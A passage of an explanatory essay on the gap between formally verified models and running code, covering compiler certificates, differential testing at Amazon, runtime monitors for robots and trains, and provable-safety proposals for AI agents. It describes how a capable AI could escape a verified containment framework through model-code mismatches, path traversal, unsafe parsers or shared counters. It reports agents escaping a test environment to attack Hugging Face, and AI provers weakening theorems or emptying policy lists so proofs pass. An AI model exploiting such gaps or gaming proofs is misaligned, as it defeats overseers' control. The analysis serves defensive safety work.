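Certificates were especially useful for code that changed often. Within minutes, the agent wrote a new rule for assigning registers that made some programs run up to 1.85 times as fast. Rinard could use it immediately because the checker's proof didn't depend on how the compiler chose registers. He later compared the two approaches on three optimizations and found that full verification took substantially more effort. The agent had also chosen slower algorithms for full verification to make the proofs easier. But checking certificates takes time. The slowest of 24 benchmark programs took 103 seconds to compile with optimizations and about 1 second without.

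When a proof was difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions or left part of the proof unfinished. As with the 1,091 empty theorems in the CompCert port, somebody still has to check the statements. Rinard read none of the verified code and only scanned the definitions on which the theorems depend, about 200 lines for the source language and 500 for the processor. A mistake in those definitions could make the theorems wrong about the real machine even though every proof passed.

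### Matching the processor and its devices

Axon's processor model does contain such a mismatch. The compiler can replace a multiplication and an addition with one fused instruction. The model rounds after each operation, but the processor rounds only once, at the end. Let a = 1 + 2⁻³⁰, b = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ and c = −1. The exact product ab is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰, which rounds to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so the model gives ab + c = 0. The processor gives −2⁻⁶⁰. If the program then tests whether the result is negative, it will take a different branch from the one in the theorem.

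Even a correct model of a processor can be insufficient. In hardware, x18 works like any other register, but macOS reserves it. Axon's model doesn't include macOS, so a proof could easily have missed the bug that a test found.

The Arm model behind seL4's binary check has better support. The project that produced it began in 2000 by proving that the design of one processor, the ARM6, correctly implements version 3 of the Arm instruction set. The later model covers versions 4 to 7 and has no proof of that kind, so its authors compared it extensively with real chips. The talk *Translation Validation for seL4* (Sewell and Myreen, 2013) says that linking to this model brings their theory "about as close to the real world as we can go".

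Some CakeML programs have proofs that go one level further, from their specifications down to the processor's design. These proofs rely on Silver, a small processor designed by Andreas Lööw, who proved that its description in Verilog, a hardware design language, implements its instruction set. Lööw also verified a tool that turns some Verilog designs into a list of connected components for a programmable chip. The proof still assumes that the physical chip behaves like those components, and it doesn't help anyone who needs an Intel or Arm processor.

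seL4's proofs assume that no device overwrites the kernel, so anyone who adds a network card with direct access to memory has to verify its driver. Doing so requires a model of how the card responds to commands, and only experiments with the card can show whether that model is right.

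## Testing and monitoring the match in operation

Engineers can compare a running system with its model even when nobody can prove that the two match. Before release, they can run the model and the code on the same inputs and look for differences. During operation, a separate program can check whether the system's behaviour fits the model.

### Cedar's model and its production code

The comparison before release is an example of differential testing. Amazon uses it for Cedar, a language for writing policies about who may do what in an application. One policy might permit the readers of a to-do list to open it, and another might forbid interns from creating new lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does.

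*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar's core, a model written in Lean and the Rust code that customers use. The Lean model has about 1,700 lines and is meant to be easy to read. The team proved theorems about it, for instance that Cedar never allows a request to which a "forbid" policy applies. The Rust code has about 15,700 lines, including optimizations, better error messages and a parser that the model lacks.

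No theorem connects the Lean model to the production Rust code. The developers could have compiled and deployed the model itself, but Lean had few libraries, and engineers investigating a failure might have had to step through the C code that Lean generates. Tools for verifying Rust directly could not yet handle enough of the language.

The tests need realistic inputs. A policy generated without regard to the rest of the input would usually mention users and attributes that don't exist, so most tests would only exercise the error handling. Cedar's main generator instead builds each input in order:

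1. It invents a schema, which lists the types of users, resources and actions.
2. It creates data that fits the schema.
3. It writes policies and requests that refer to this data.

Another generator allows type errors in the policies' conditions, so the tests also cover error handling. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the main generator were simply "true" or "false". The developers added a generator for more varied expressions, which reduced this share to 9.7%.

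In 2024, each group of Cedar tests ran for six hours a day, and most groups tested millions of inputs. The slides of a 2026 talk, *Lean*, put the total at about 100 million differential tests a night. According to Lean's website, the model takes 5 microseconds per test and the Rust code takes 7, so the model doesn't slow the testing. Amazon releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

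Disselkoen and colleagues counted the bugs that each method had found:

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about the model | 4 | The validator, which checks policies for type errors in advance, could run forever |
| Comparing the model with the Rust code | 10 | The Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, and the model did not |
| Testing properties of the Rust code alone | 11 | The formatter deleted some comments |

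A difference between the model and the code doesn't show which one is wrong. In one case, the model wrongly rejected the valid address `::`. In another, the two measured the length of a string differently. The letter é, typed as an e followed by an accent, takes three bytes and consists of two Unicode characters, but a reader sees one. The developers decided that measuring string length would confuse users and removed the feature.

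Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators almost never produced, three involved malformed files that the generators could not produce, and three were in functions that the tests did not call. One of the nine was the bug that could make the validator run forever, which the developers found because Lean requires a proof that every recursive function terminates. Another was in the Rust code for `in`, the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group, so a mistake there could affect who gets access.

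### Testing on live traffic

Amazon's cloud services use a different authorization engine, which handles more than a billion requests per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues replaced it over four years. They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that the engine met its specification and translated it to Java.

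The old engine had no formal specification, so the developers had to reconstruct one from its code and documentation. They checked the reconstruction using existing tests and automatically generated inputs. During 2023, they ran the new engine in the background on live requests and compared its answers with the old engine's, starting with 0.1% of requests and gradually increasing to all of them.

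The live requests exposed seven mismatches that the earlier tests had missed, all caused by the specification. For example, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs. Milliseconds seemed unimportant because policy changes can take seconds to spread through Amazon's network, but the old engine kept them, so the two engines sometimes gave different answers. Further proofs about the code would not have revealed this, because the code met its specification.

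The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, and Amazon switched to it in 2024. The old engine ran in the background for another month, and the team found no further differences.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the model and the code agree on N inputs, each drawn independently from the inputs that occur in ordinary use. Let p be the probability that they differ on such an input. A 95% upper bound on p follows in three steps:

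1. The probability of N agreements in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. The bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%. If the true value were any higher, a clean record would be even less likely. So (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N.

To check their port of CompCert to Lean, Wang and colleagues ran 202 functions from its specification alongside the originals. The results were identical on all 37.4 million inputs. If the 3/N rule applied, the upper bound would be

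3 / 37,400,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one difference in 12.5 million inputs. This is for all the functions together. Each function had about 185,000 inputs on average, which would give a bound of about one in 62,000.

But the rule doesn't apply, because Wang and colleagues did not draw their inputs from ordinary use. They favoured awkward values, such as infinities and numbers exactly halfway between two that the format can represent. Such tests are good for finding bugs, and for basic floating-point arithmetic they are the only evidence that the Lean specification agrees with the original. They don't show how often the two would differ in practice. The tests also used a fixed random seed, so rerunning them would repeat the same inputs and add nothing to N.

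Amazon's live requests fit the rule better. For 10¹⁵ requests, the bound is 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At a billion requests per second, a rate equal to the bound would produce a different decision about once every four days. But the requests were not independent, because programs often repeat the same ones. A new service could also send requests unlike any in past traffic.

The bound is no help against an attacker, who can choose the input. The memory overflow in kirancodes.me's lean-zip experiment could occur with only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes. Even 10¹⁵ tests with random sizes would have had only about a 0.1% chance of finding it, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

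Tests can also miss whatever the people who write them overlooked. Si and Zhang had tested each type of Scratch edit separately, so the eight unsafe edits went unnoticed until the audit.

Finding no mismatches is stronger evidence if the tests can detect deliberate errors. Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened one of the port's optimizations and compared the output on 180 programs. The change altered the output of 27 (15%). A test on only 20 randomly chosen programs would have had about a 4% chance of missing it.

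### Deriving a monitor from a model

The model of a machine that moves has to describe the physical world as well as the software. Nobody can prove that the world refines a model, because nobody has an exact description of the world. But a runtime monitor can check during a run whether that run fits the model.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a water tank as an example. Its level x must never exceed the maximum m. The controller adjusts the flow f at least every ε seconds, and the model lets it choose any flow with

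−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε.

If the tank has room for one more litre, a controller that acts at least every two seconds can add up to half a litre per second without causing an overflow before its next decision.

ModelPlex checks whether the model allows the change from one state of the system to the next. A monitor that only checked whether x is greater than m would detect an overflow after it had happened. The model's free choices and differential equations make the change hard to check directly during a run. ModelPlex therefore uses a theorem prover beforehand to derive a formula that contains only arithmetic, and proves that if the formula is true, the model allows the change. While the system runs, the monitor only has to put the measured numbers into the formula.

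ModelPlex can produce three kinds of monitor:

- A controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect. If the model doesn't allow the decision, a safe action replaces it.
- A model monitor checks whether successive measurements fit the model's description of the physical world.
- A prediction monitor checks whether a decision would still be safe if the physical world deviated from the model by up to a given amount.

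The controller can be any program, even an unverified one. For the tank, it could follow a complicated strategy to save energy, and the proof would still apply as long as every flow it chose was within the limits.

### A robot that stops in time

VeriPhy takes a monitor of this kind all the way to machine code. In the main example from Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, a small robot drives towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed V is 25 cm/s, and it makes a new decision at least every ε = 0.22 seconds. Between decisions it can travel at most

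εV = 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 cm.

The model therefore lets the robot drive at any speed up to V if d is at least 5.5 cm, and otherwise requires it to stop. The fallback action is to set the speed to 0, which the model always allows.

| Measured distance | Speed the controller chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 cm | 25 cm/s | The robot drives |
| 6 cm | 25 cm/s | The robot drives, with at least 0.5 cm left at the next decision |
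| 5 cm | 25 cm/s | The fallback stops the robot, which could otherwise have hit the obstacle |
| 5 cm | 10 cm/s | The fallback stops the robot, although it would have moved at most 2.2 cm |

The last row shows that the monitor can reject a safe decision. It checks whether the model allows the decision, and this simple model doesn't allow slow driving near an obstacle.

Another check compares the measurements with the model's physics. Suppose the robot starts 6 cm from an obstacle at full speed and takes its next measurement after 0.12 seconds. According to the model, 3 cm should remain. The monitor requires at least 25 × (0.22 − 0.12) = 2.5 cm, the distance the robot would travel at full speed in the rest of the 0.22 seconds. If the sensor reports 2 cm, perhaps because the obstacle has moved closer, the monitor raises an alarm.

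Bohrer and colleagues also gave a real robot a faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

To run these checks on a processor, VeriPhy replaces each real number with two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. The robot measures speed in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds, so εV is 220 × 250 = 55,000 micrometres. If a sum is too large for 32 bits, the program records infinity instead of letting the sum wrap around. A comparison can be true, false or unknown, and the program uses the fallback if the result for a decision is unknown. CakeML compiles the program, and a chain of proofs in three provers connects the machine code to the original model.

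The resulting theorem guarantees that the robot is safe if the program reports no mismatch with the physical model and doesn't run out of memory. The theorem also assumes exact sensor readings, but the robot's distance sensor could be wrong by up to 3 cm. If it reported 6 cm when the true distance was 3 cm, the monitor would let the robot drive into the obstacle. Bohrer and colleagues therefore left a safety margin of about 3 cm.

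### Coded processors on trains

Railway engineers use run-time checks to catch errors in compilers and hardware. Programmers develop the software of many driverless metros with the B method, turning an abstract specification into a program step by step and proving each step correct. For line 14 of the Paris metro, more than 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of Ada. The proofs don't show that the Ada compiler and the processor work correctly.

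A coded processor checks this during operation by storing each number in a form that also identifies the variable it belongs to. In a simplified version, every variable has a fixed signature, and the computer stores a value x as 97x plus the signature. Suppose a program adds two variables, a and b:

| Variable | Value | Signature | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 5 | 97 × 3 + 5 = 296 |
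| b | 4 | 11 | 97 × 4 + 11 = 399 |
| a + b | 7 | 16 | 296 + 399 = 695 |

Dividing 695 by 97 gives 7 with remainder 16. A separate tool can work out from the source program, without using the compiler, that the remainder must be 5 + 11 = 16.

Suppose a compiler error makes the program add another variable, c, instead of b. If c is also 4 but has signature 20, the total is 296 + 408 = 704. The result is still correct at 7, but the remainder is 25, so the check detects the error. If a hardware fault flips the lowest bit of 695, the number becomes 694 and the remainder 15, which also fails the check. Real systems use much larger numbers. With n-bit signatures, the chance of missing an error is below 2⁻ⁿ.

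Siemens combined this technique with B for its metros. Dollé (2006), in *Vital Software*, reports that the technique detects any run-time error caused by the compiler or a hardware failure, and that the unit then goes into a safe state. But an optimization in the compiled code can alter the signatures and make the check fail when nothing is wrong.

*The CLEARSY Safety Platform 5 years of research development and deployment* (2023), written by the platform's makers, describes a later design that combines two processors with B and code generators. The generators and compilers don't have to be error-free, because the platform is designed to detect when the two copies of the program behave differently. It can't detect an error that affects both copies in the same way.

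### What monitors miss

A monitor can only check the information it receives. The robot's distance sensor covers 25 degrees and detects about 94% of obstacles. If it misses one, the monitor's formula may be true while the robot is about to crash. A coded processor can't detect a wrong sensor reading either, because it only checks that the computer has processed the reading as the program requires. It also can't detect a mistake in the specification, since the expected signatures come from a program that contains the same mistake.

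Commands can also bypass a monitor. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the monitor is between the controller and the motors and can veto the controller's decisions. If the controller can reach the motors by another route, the monitor can't veto commands sent that way.

A monitor may detect a problem too late to prevent harm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that a system can recover from a bad decision by discarding it before it has any physical effect. But when the physical world departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only from measurements taken afterwards. VeriPhy then ends its control loop and switches to an unverified emergency routine. Stopping a robot, for example, may not help if an obstacle keeps moving towards it.

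Prediction monitors can act earlier, but someone has to decide in advance how far the world might deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer note that no guarantee is possible without such a limit. A generous limit makes the system safer but triggers the fallback more often.

The monitor is also executed code, so it can differ from its own model. VeriPhy's proofs rely on about 150 lines of definitions that describe how the sensors, motors and other outside functions behave. Users have to write the C code for these functions, and nobody has proved that it fits the definitions. The proofs also assume that the unverified controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory. The monitor's running time counts towards the 0.22 seconds between decisions. VeriPhy frees unused memory after every cycle to avoid a long pause that would delay the next decision.

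## What provable-safety proposals for AI assume about running code

VeriPhy lets an unverified program steer the robot because a verified monitor overrides every decision that violates the model. Some researchers want to control advanced AI similarly, by letting an AI system act only when a proof shows that the action, or the program that carries it out, meets a specification. Such a proof is about a model, so these proposals depend on how well the model matches the software and hardware in use.

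### Proof-carrying code on hardware that checks it

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. However intelligent a system is, they reason, it can't prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. Their plan has three steps:

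1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI turns these into proof-carrying code, software that can supply a proof that it meets its specification.
3. A worldwide standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to refuse any code without such a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the deployed programs generally be ordinary code, which an AI would write or extract from a trained network, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. People would keep control of the specifications and the proof checker. The checker can be small (one for the proof language Metamath has 300 lines of Python), but it runs on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor, so the trusted computing base is much larger than the checker.

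Tegmark and Omohundro discuss hardware at length. They want graphics processors that run only proof-carrying code and DNA synthesizers that refuse to operate without a proof of safety. They acknowledge that some of the necessary parts don't exist yet. The open problems they list include proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack, and making sensors trustworthy when somebody could alter the video from a single camera. They also mention a chip with a hidden capacitor that opens a backdoor once a rare instruction has charged it enough. A proof about the chip's intended design would not cover the capacitor.

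Tegmark and Omohundro's list of research problems has no entry for compilers. Necula and Lee's original proof-carrying code used proofs about machine code, so its users didn't have to trust a compiler. They would have to if the proofs were about source code. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that an operating system could save time by checking each program's proof once and remembering the result. This is safe only if the system ensures that it later runs exactly the same bytes. Lean didn't ensure this when it accepted Tomar's proof of `False` from an outdated library.

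Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. They infer from Gödel's completeness theorem that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can fail in some way that a powerful AI may find. This is right in principle for a fully described machine, because if the property holds, a list of every state the machine can reach would prove it. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, so a safe system may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. The argument also applies only to the machine as described. If the description omits the hidden capacitor, a safety property can be proved and still fail on the real machine.

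### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed to a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing how far the AI meets the specification in the world model

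For VeriPhy's robot, the world model would include how far the robot can travel between decisions, and the specification would require the robot never to hit the obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues have more ambitious uses in mind, including diagnosing illness and managing data centres.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. The scale for verifiers runs from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary tests and fuzzing are at levels 1 to 5. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least quantify what it has not yet covered.

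The world model may itself be wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε in each of n steps, an AI that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a million steps, this is only 37%. At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before the next period, which keeps n small. The formula, like the 3/N rule for clean test records, is little help against an attacker who can trigger a software fault at will.

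Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model should cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that bears on the specification. Read strictly, this includes the effects of compiler bugs and faulty memory. They also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, and they describe Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to build systems from verified sensors, memory and processors. They would monitor the AI during operation and disable it if the world model proved inaccurate. Because switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, for example, they want a trustworthy backup to take over.

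### Objections about complexity

Doubts about provable safety are older than these two proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was unconvinced that provably safe AGI was feasible. He suspected that a proof would work only for a fictitious design that needed far too much computing power to build. He also thought that even a proof about a real design might become irrelevant when physics was next revised. The paper also includes the view that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is probably impossible.

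Tegmark and Omohundro answer the point about complexity by replacing the network with ordinary code and having AI search for the proofs. People would only have to understand the specification and the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require anyone to understand the AI, as long as the verifier checks its outputs. On physics, they reply that today's theories are accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions.

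The complexity of the outside world is harder to deal with, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

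The argument from dangerous AI is weaker than it seems, because an AI could plan well with a model that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity. They suggest proving safety for a whole set of possible behaviours. This avoids predicting what a person will do, but the larger the set, the fewer actions the verifier can approve.

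### ARIA's programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024, with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original aim was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

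Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann has made society's resilience to AI the new priority.

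The programme now aims to help fleets of AI agents produce verified software and other systems, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 had one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation. Dalrymple had suggested, as a demonstration, a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now connect over the internet. The programme ends in late 2027.

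This change brings ARIA closer to the problems of executed code. Its list of possible applications includes verified compilers, processors, and firmware proved against models of the hardware. Ammann also argues that when one organization passes a proof to another, the recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

### A verified framework for AI agents

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files or calling other programs. Developers call this software an agent framework. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the framework and leave the model unverified.

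The proof is written in Dafny, the language Amazon used for its new authorization engine. In the proof, the AI is a function with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. Dafny has no information about how the function chooses an action, so the proof has to work for every possible one. How the network rounds its numbers and how busy its server is therefore don't affect the proof.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework of about 100 lines. Their version has only four kinds of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on a list, and take only a limited number of steps. Suppose the folder is `/work`, the only listed tool is `search`, and the limit is ten steps:

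| What the AI asks for | What the framework should do |
|---|---|
| Read `/work/notes.txt` | Read the file |
| Read `/home/keys.txt` | Nothing |
| Call `search` | Call the tool |
| Call `delete` | Nothing |
| An eleventh step | Nothing |

The proof uses an abstract model, which describes safe behaviour at the boundary, and a concrete model of how the framework works. Both receive the same actions and produce events, such as a file being read. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The main theorem has two conditions:

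- Every step of the abstract model obeys the policy, whatever actions the AI chooses.
- The concrete model refines the abstract one. There is a forward simulation between them, like the one for the clock and the two-bit counter, but matching steps must also have the same action. If the abstract step in a pair obeys the policy, so must the concrete one.

Any run of the concrete model therefore has a matching abstract run with the same actions. The abstract run obeys the policy, so the concrete run does too, no matter which AI supplies the actions. A corollary extends the result to the deployed system if every externally visible effect corresponds to an event in the concrete model, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity.

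Dafny's compiler then translates the verified program into Python. The function with no body becomes a call to a small piece of handwritten code, which fetches the AI's next action. Users have to trust:

- the policy
- the definitions that match states and events in the two models
- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- the parser that turns the AI's text into an action, and the code that passes the action on
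- the assumption that no effect bypasses the framework

Users don't have to trust the AI, its training or its prompts. But the theorem is about the Dafny version of PocketFlow, so somebody who installs the original, written directly in Python, doesn't get the guarantee.

### Three premises

The argument for the safety of the deployed agent has three premises:

1. The model permits only allowed events.
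2. The running code refines the model.
3. Every external effect passes through the running code.

In terms of sets, where an event includes the circumstances in which it happens, this amounts to

external effects ⊆ events of the code ⊆ events of the model ⊆ allowed events.

Every external effect is then an allowed event. None of the premises is about the AI, so the conclusion holds for any AI. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware relies on similar premises but has to guard a much larger boundary, which includes laboratories and chip factories.

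Weak specifications threaten the premise that the model permits only allowed events. Moon and Varshney found an example in their own experiments, in which Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two agents. The AI normally derived the safety properties without seeing the implementation, so that it couldn't simply restate what the code did. One agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the policy template had a field for tool calls and none for documents, so the AI used the tool-call field to represent documents.

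In a comparison run, Moon and Varshney let the AI see the implementation, and the AI left the field empty. The policy then required every item on an empty list to be allowed, which is true whatever the agent reads. Dafny accepted the proof, as did three automatic quality checks, two of which test whether a deliberately damaged proof fails.

The rule about files may also have a hole. The published theorem requires each file's path to satisfy `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. When the workspace root is `/work`, the path `/work/../private/key` starts with it, but `..` means the parent folder, so the file is outside `/work`. If `StartsWith` only compares text, as its name suggests, the policy allows this file unless other code simplifies the path first.

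The premise that the running code refines the model depends on Dafny's compiler being correct, just as ordinary Rocq extraction depends on the extractor. Moon and Varshney ran the generated Python on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence, but the tests cover only some sequences of actions. The concrete model also leaves out concurrency. Suppose the limit is ten steps, the agent has taken nine, and two copies of the loop share one counter. Both copies can read 9 before either adds 1, and both then take a step, making 11 steps in total.

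Foreign functions can break the premise that every external effect passes through the running code. The parser handles the AI's text before the framework has an action to check. Some Python libraries for reading structured data can execute code hidden in that data, and if the parser used one of these, the AI's text could run code without the AI choosing an action. A tool on the approved list can also have further effects. Moon and Varshney warn that an interface with a general command shell is only as safe as the shell, since the framework checks only the permitted call to the shell, and the command can then do almost anything. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in this sort of connecting code.

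A sandbox, which restricts what a program can request from the operating system, can block other routes. The premise then depends on the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. A verified kernel such as seL4 would reduce this risk, but most AI agents run on Linux.

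### Does the guarantee weaken as AI improves?

Moon and Varshney claim that a more capable AI doesn't weaken their guarantee. Their theorem relies on the running system matching its specification, which they call "a property of deterministic code that does not weaken with model capability". Alignment training, by contrast, relies on assumptions about the AI's behaviour that become harder to verify as the AI improves.

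If the three premises are true, the claim is correct. A stronger AI may choose a cleverer sequence of actions, but the theorem already covers every sequence. If a premise is false, however, a stronger AI is more likely to find the mismatch. Suppose each attempt finds it with probability q, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose an AI makes repeated independent attempts to find a mismatch between the verified model and the running code, and each succeeds with probability q. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is about 1% if q is one in a million, but about 63% if q is one in ten thousand. If no mismatch exists, both probabilities are 0, however capable the AI is. The danger is realistic, since AI helped find several of the faults in Lean's kernel, library and runtime that came to light in 2026.

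Moon and Varshney reply that people can trace and repair such a mismatch. The framework is ordinary software, so its developers can use the best available AI to search it for faults before they deploy it. Once they fix a fault, it stays fixed until somebody changes the code.

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why searching for failures isn't enough to show that a program is safe. Σ₁ statements claim that something exists, such as an input that breaks a program, so an attacker can prove one by finding a single example. A defender has to prove a Π₁ statement, which covers all cases, such as "no input breaks this program", and no finite list of tests can do that.

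AI can't remove this asymmetry by suggesting better tests. Kang and Kim prove that any automated search that always stops will find nothing in infinitely many unsafe programs. The result applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, but still have far too many states to check one by one. A defender with a better AI will find more faults, but can't conclude from an unsuccessful search that none remain. A proof can establish that none remain in a particular program. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest if developers use AI to prove that the code matches the model, not only to look for mismatches.

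A year without a breach is weak evidence about a new and stronger model, because that model may try actions that the old one never tried. Developers would need to repeat the search with each new model before connecting it to the framework.

A more capable AI can also do more harm through allowed events. For example, if the policy lets an agent send messages to customers, the agent can persuade a customer to reveal a password even when all three premises are true. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and persuasion from their guarantee and recommend other methods for them.

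### Where risk remains after a proof

Even with a proof that a system is safe, Kang and Kim see four places where risk remains:

| Place | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | It accepts only valid proofs | A kernel bug lets through a proof of `False` |
| Theory | Its axioms don't contradict each other | A programmer adds an axiom that some natural number is below 0 |
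| Definitions | The specification expresses what people mean by "safe" | The policy checks a list that is always empty |
| Schema | The deployed system can do nothing that the model can't | A program reaches the network by a route missing from the model |

By "schema", Kang and Kim mean the rules that connect each symbol in the model to something in the real world.

The only assumption needed about the theory is that its axioms are consistent. If the theory proved an unsafe program safe, some input would make the program violate its specification after a finite number of steps. Following those steps would give a proof of the violation in the same theory, so the theory would contradict itself. Such a theory, like Rocq's, can't prove its own consistency, but mathematicians have studied the standard theories for about a century, and every other proof in a theory also depends on its consistency.

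The schema is different because someone has to compare it with each deployed system, and attackers will test it. Kang and Kim's example of a schema failure is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

They hold that no proof inside the theory can show the schema to be wrong, so people have to judge it from outside. But proofs can reduce how much they have to judge. If the model is a Dafny program, the schema has to account for the compiler, the Python interpreter, the operating system and the hardware. If the model describes machine code, as in the check of seL4's binary, the schema doesn't have to account for the compiler.

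Kang and Kim also say that different proofs can share everything except the schema. This is true of the verifier and the theory, but only partly true of the definitions, because somebody has to decide which files and tools to allow for each agent.

### Measures a proposal could adopt

Developers who claim that an AI system is provably safe could publish a list of what is in its trusted computing base, as the developers of seL4 and mlkem-native do. For an agent framework, the list should include the policy, the compiler, the parser, every tool the agent may call, and the operating-system settings that block other routes. It should also give each item's version and a hash of the deployed files. Anyone who receives a proof could then check that it applies to the files on their own computer, which would address part of Ammann's concern about proofs that pass between organizations.

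An override audit could list every function whose executed code differs from the definition used in proofs, along with every foreign function and unproved assumption. Hellwig's script does this for overrides in one project's own definitions. A safety audit should also cover the standard library, because it contained the faulty override of `Array.foldl`. Developers could run the audit after each change and block the release if the list contains a new, unreviewed entry. Overrides without a proof would need differential testing.

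Agent frameworks can also be small enough for validated compilation. The seL4 kernel, whose binary Sewell and colleagues checked, is almost a hundred times as long as PocketFlow. The obstacle is Python, whose interpreter is far larger than the framework. The developers would probably have to compile the framework to C and validate the binary, or rewrite it in a language with a verified compiler, such as CakeML.

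To detect effects that bypass the framework, developers could use a monitor that the agent can't access. It would compare the operating system's record of opened files and network connections with the framework's record of permitted events. A connection with no matching event would show that something had bypassed the framework. The monitor could also check whether each file the operating system opened was in the folder named in the policy, which would detect paths that use ".." to leave that folder. Checking afterwards can't undo a payment or restore a deleted database, so the system would have to hold such actions until the monitor approved them.
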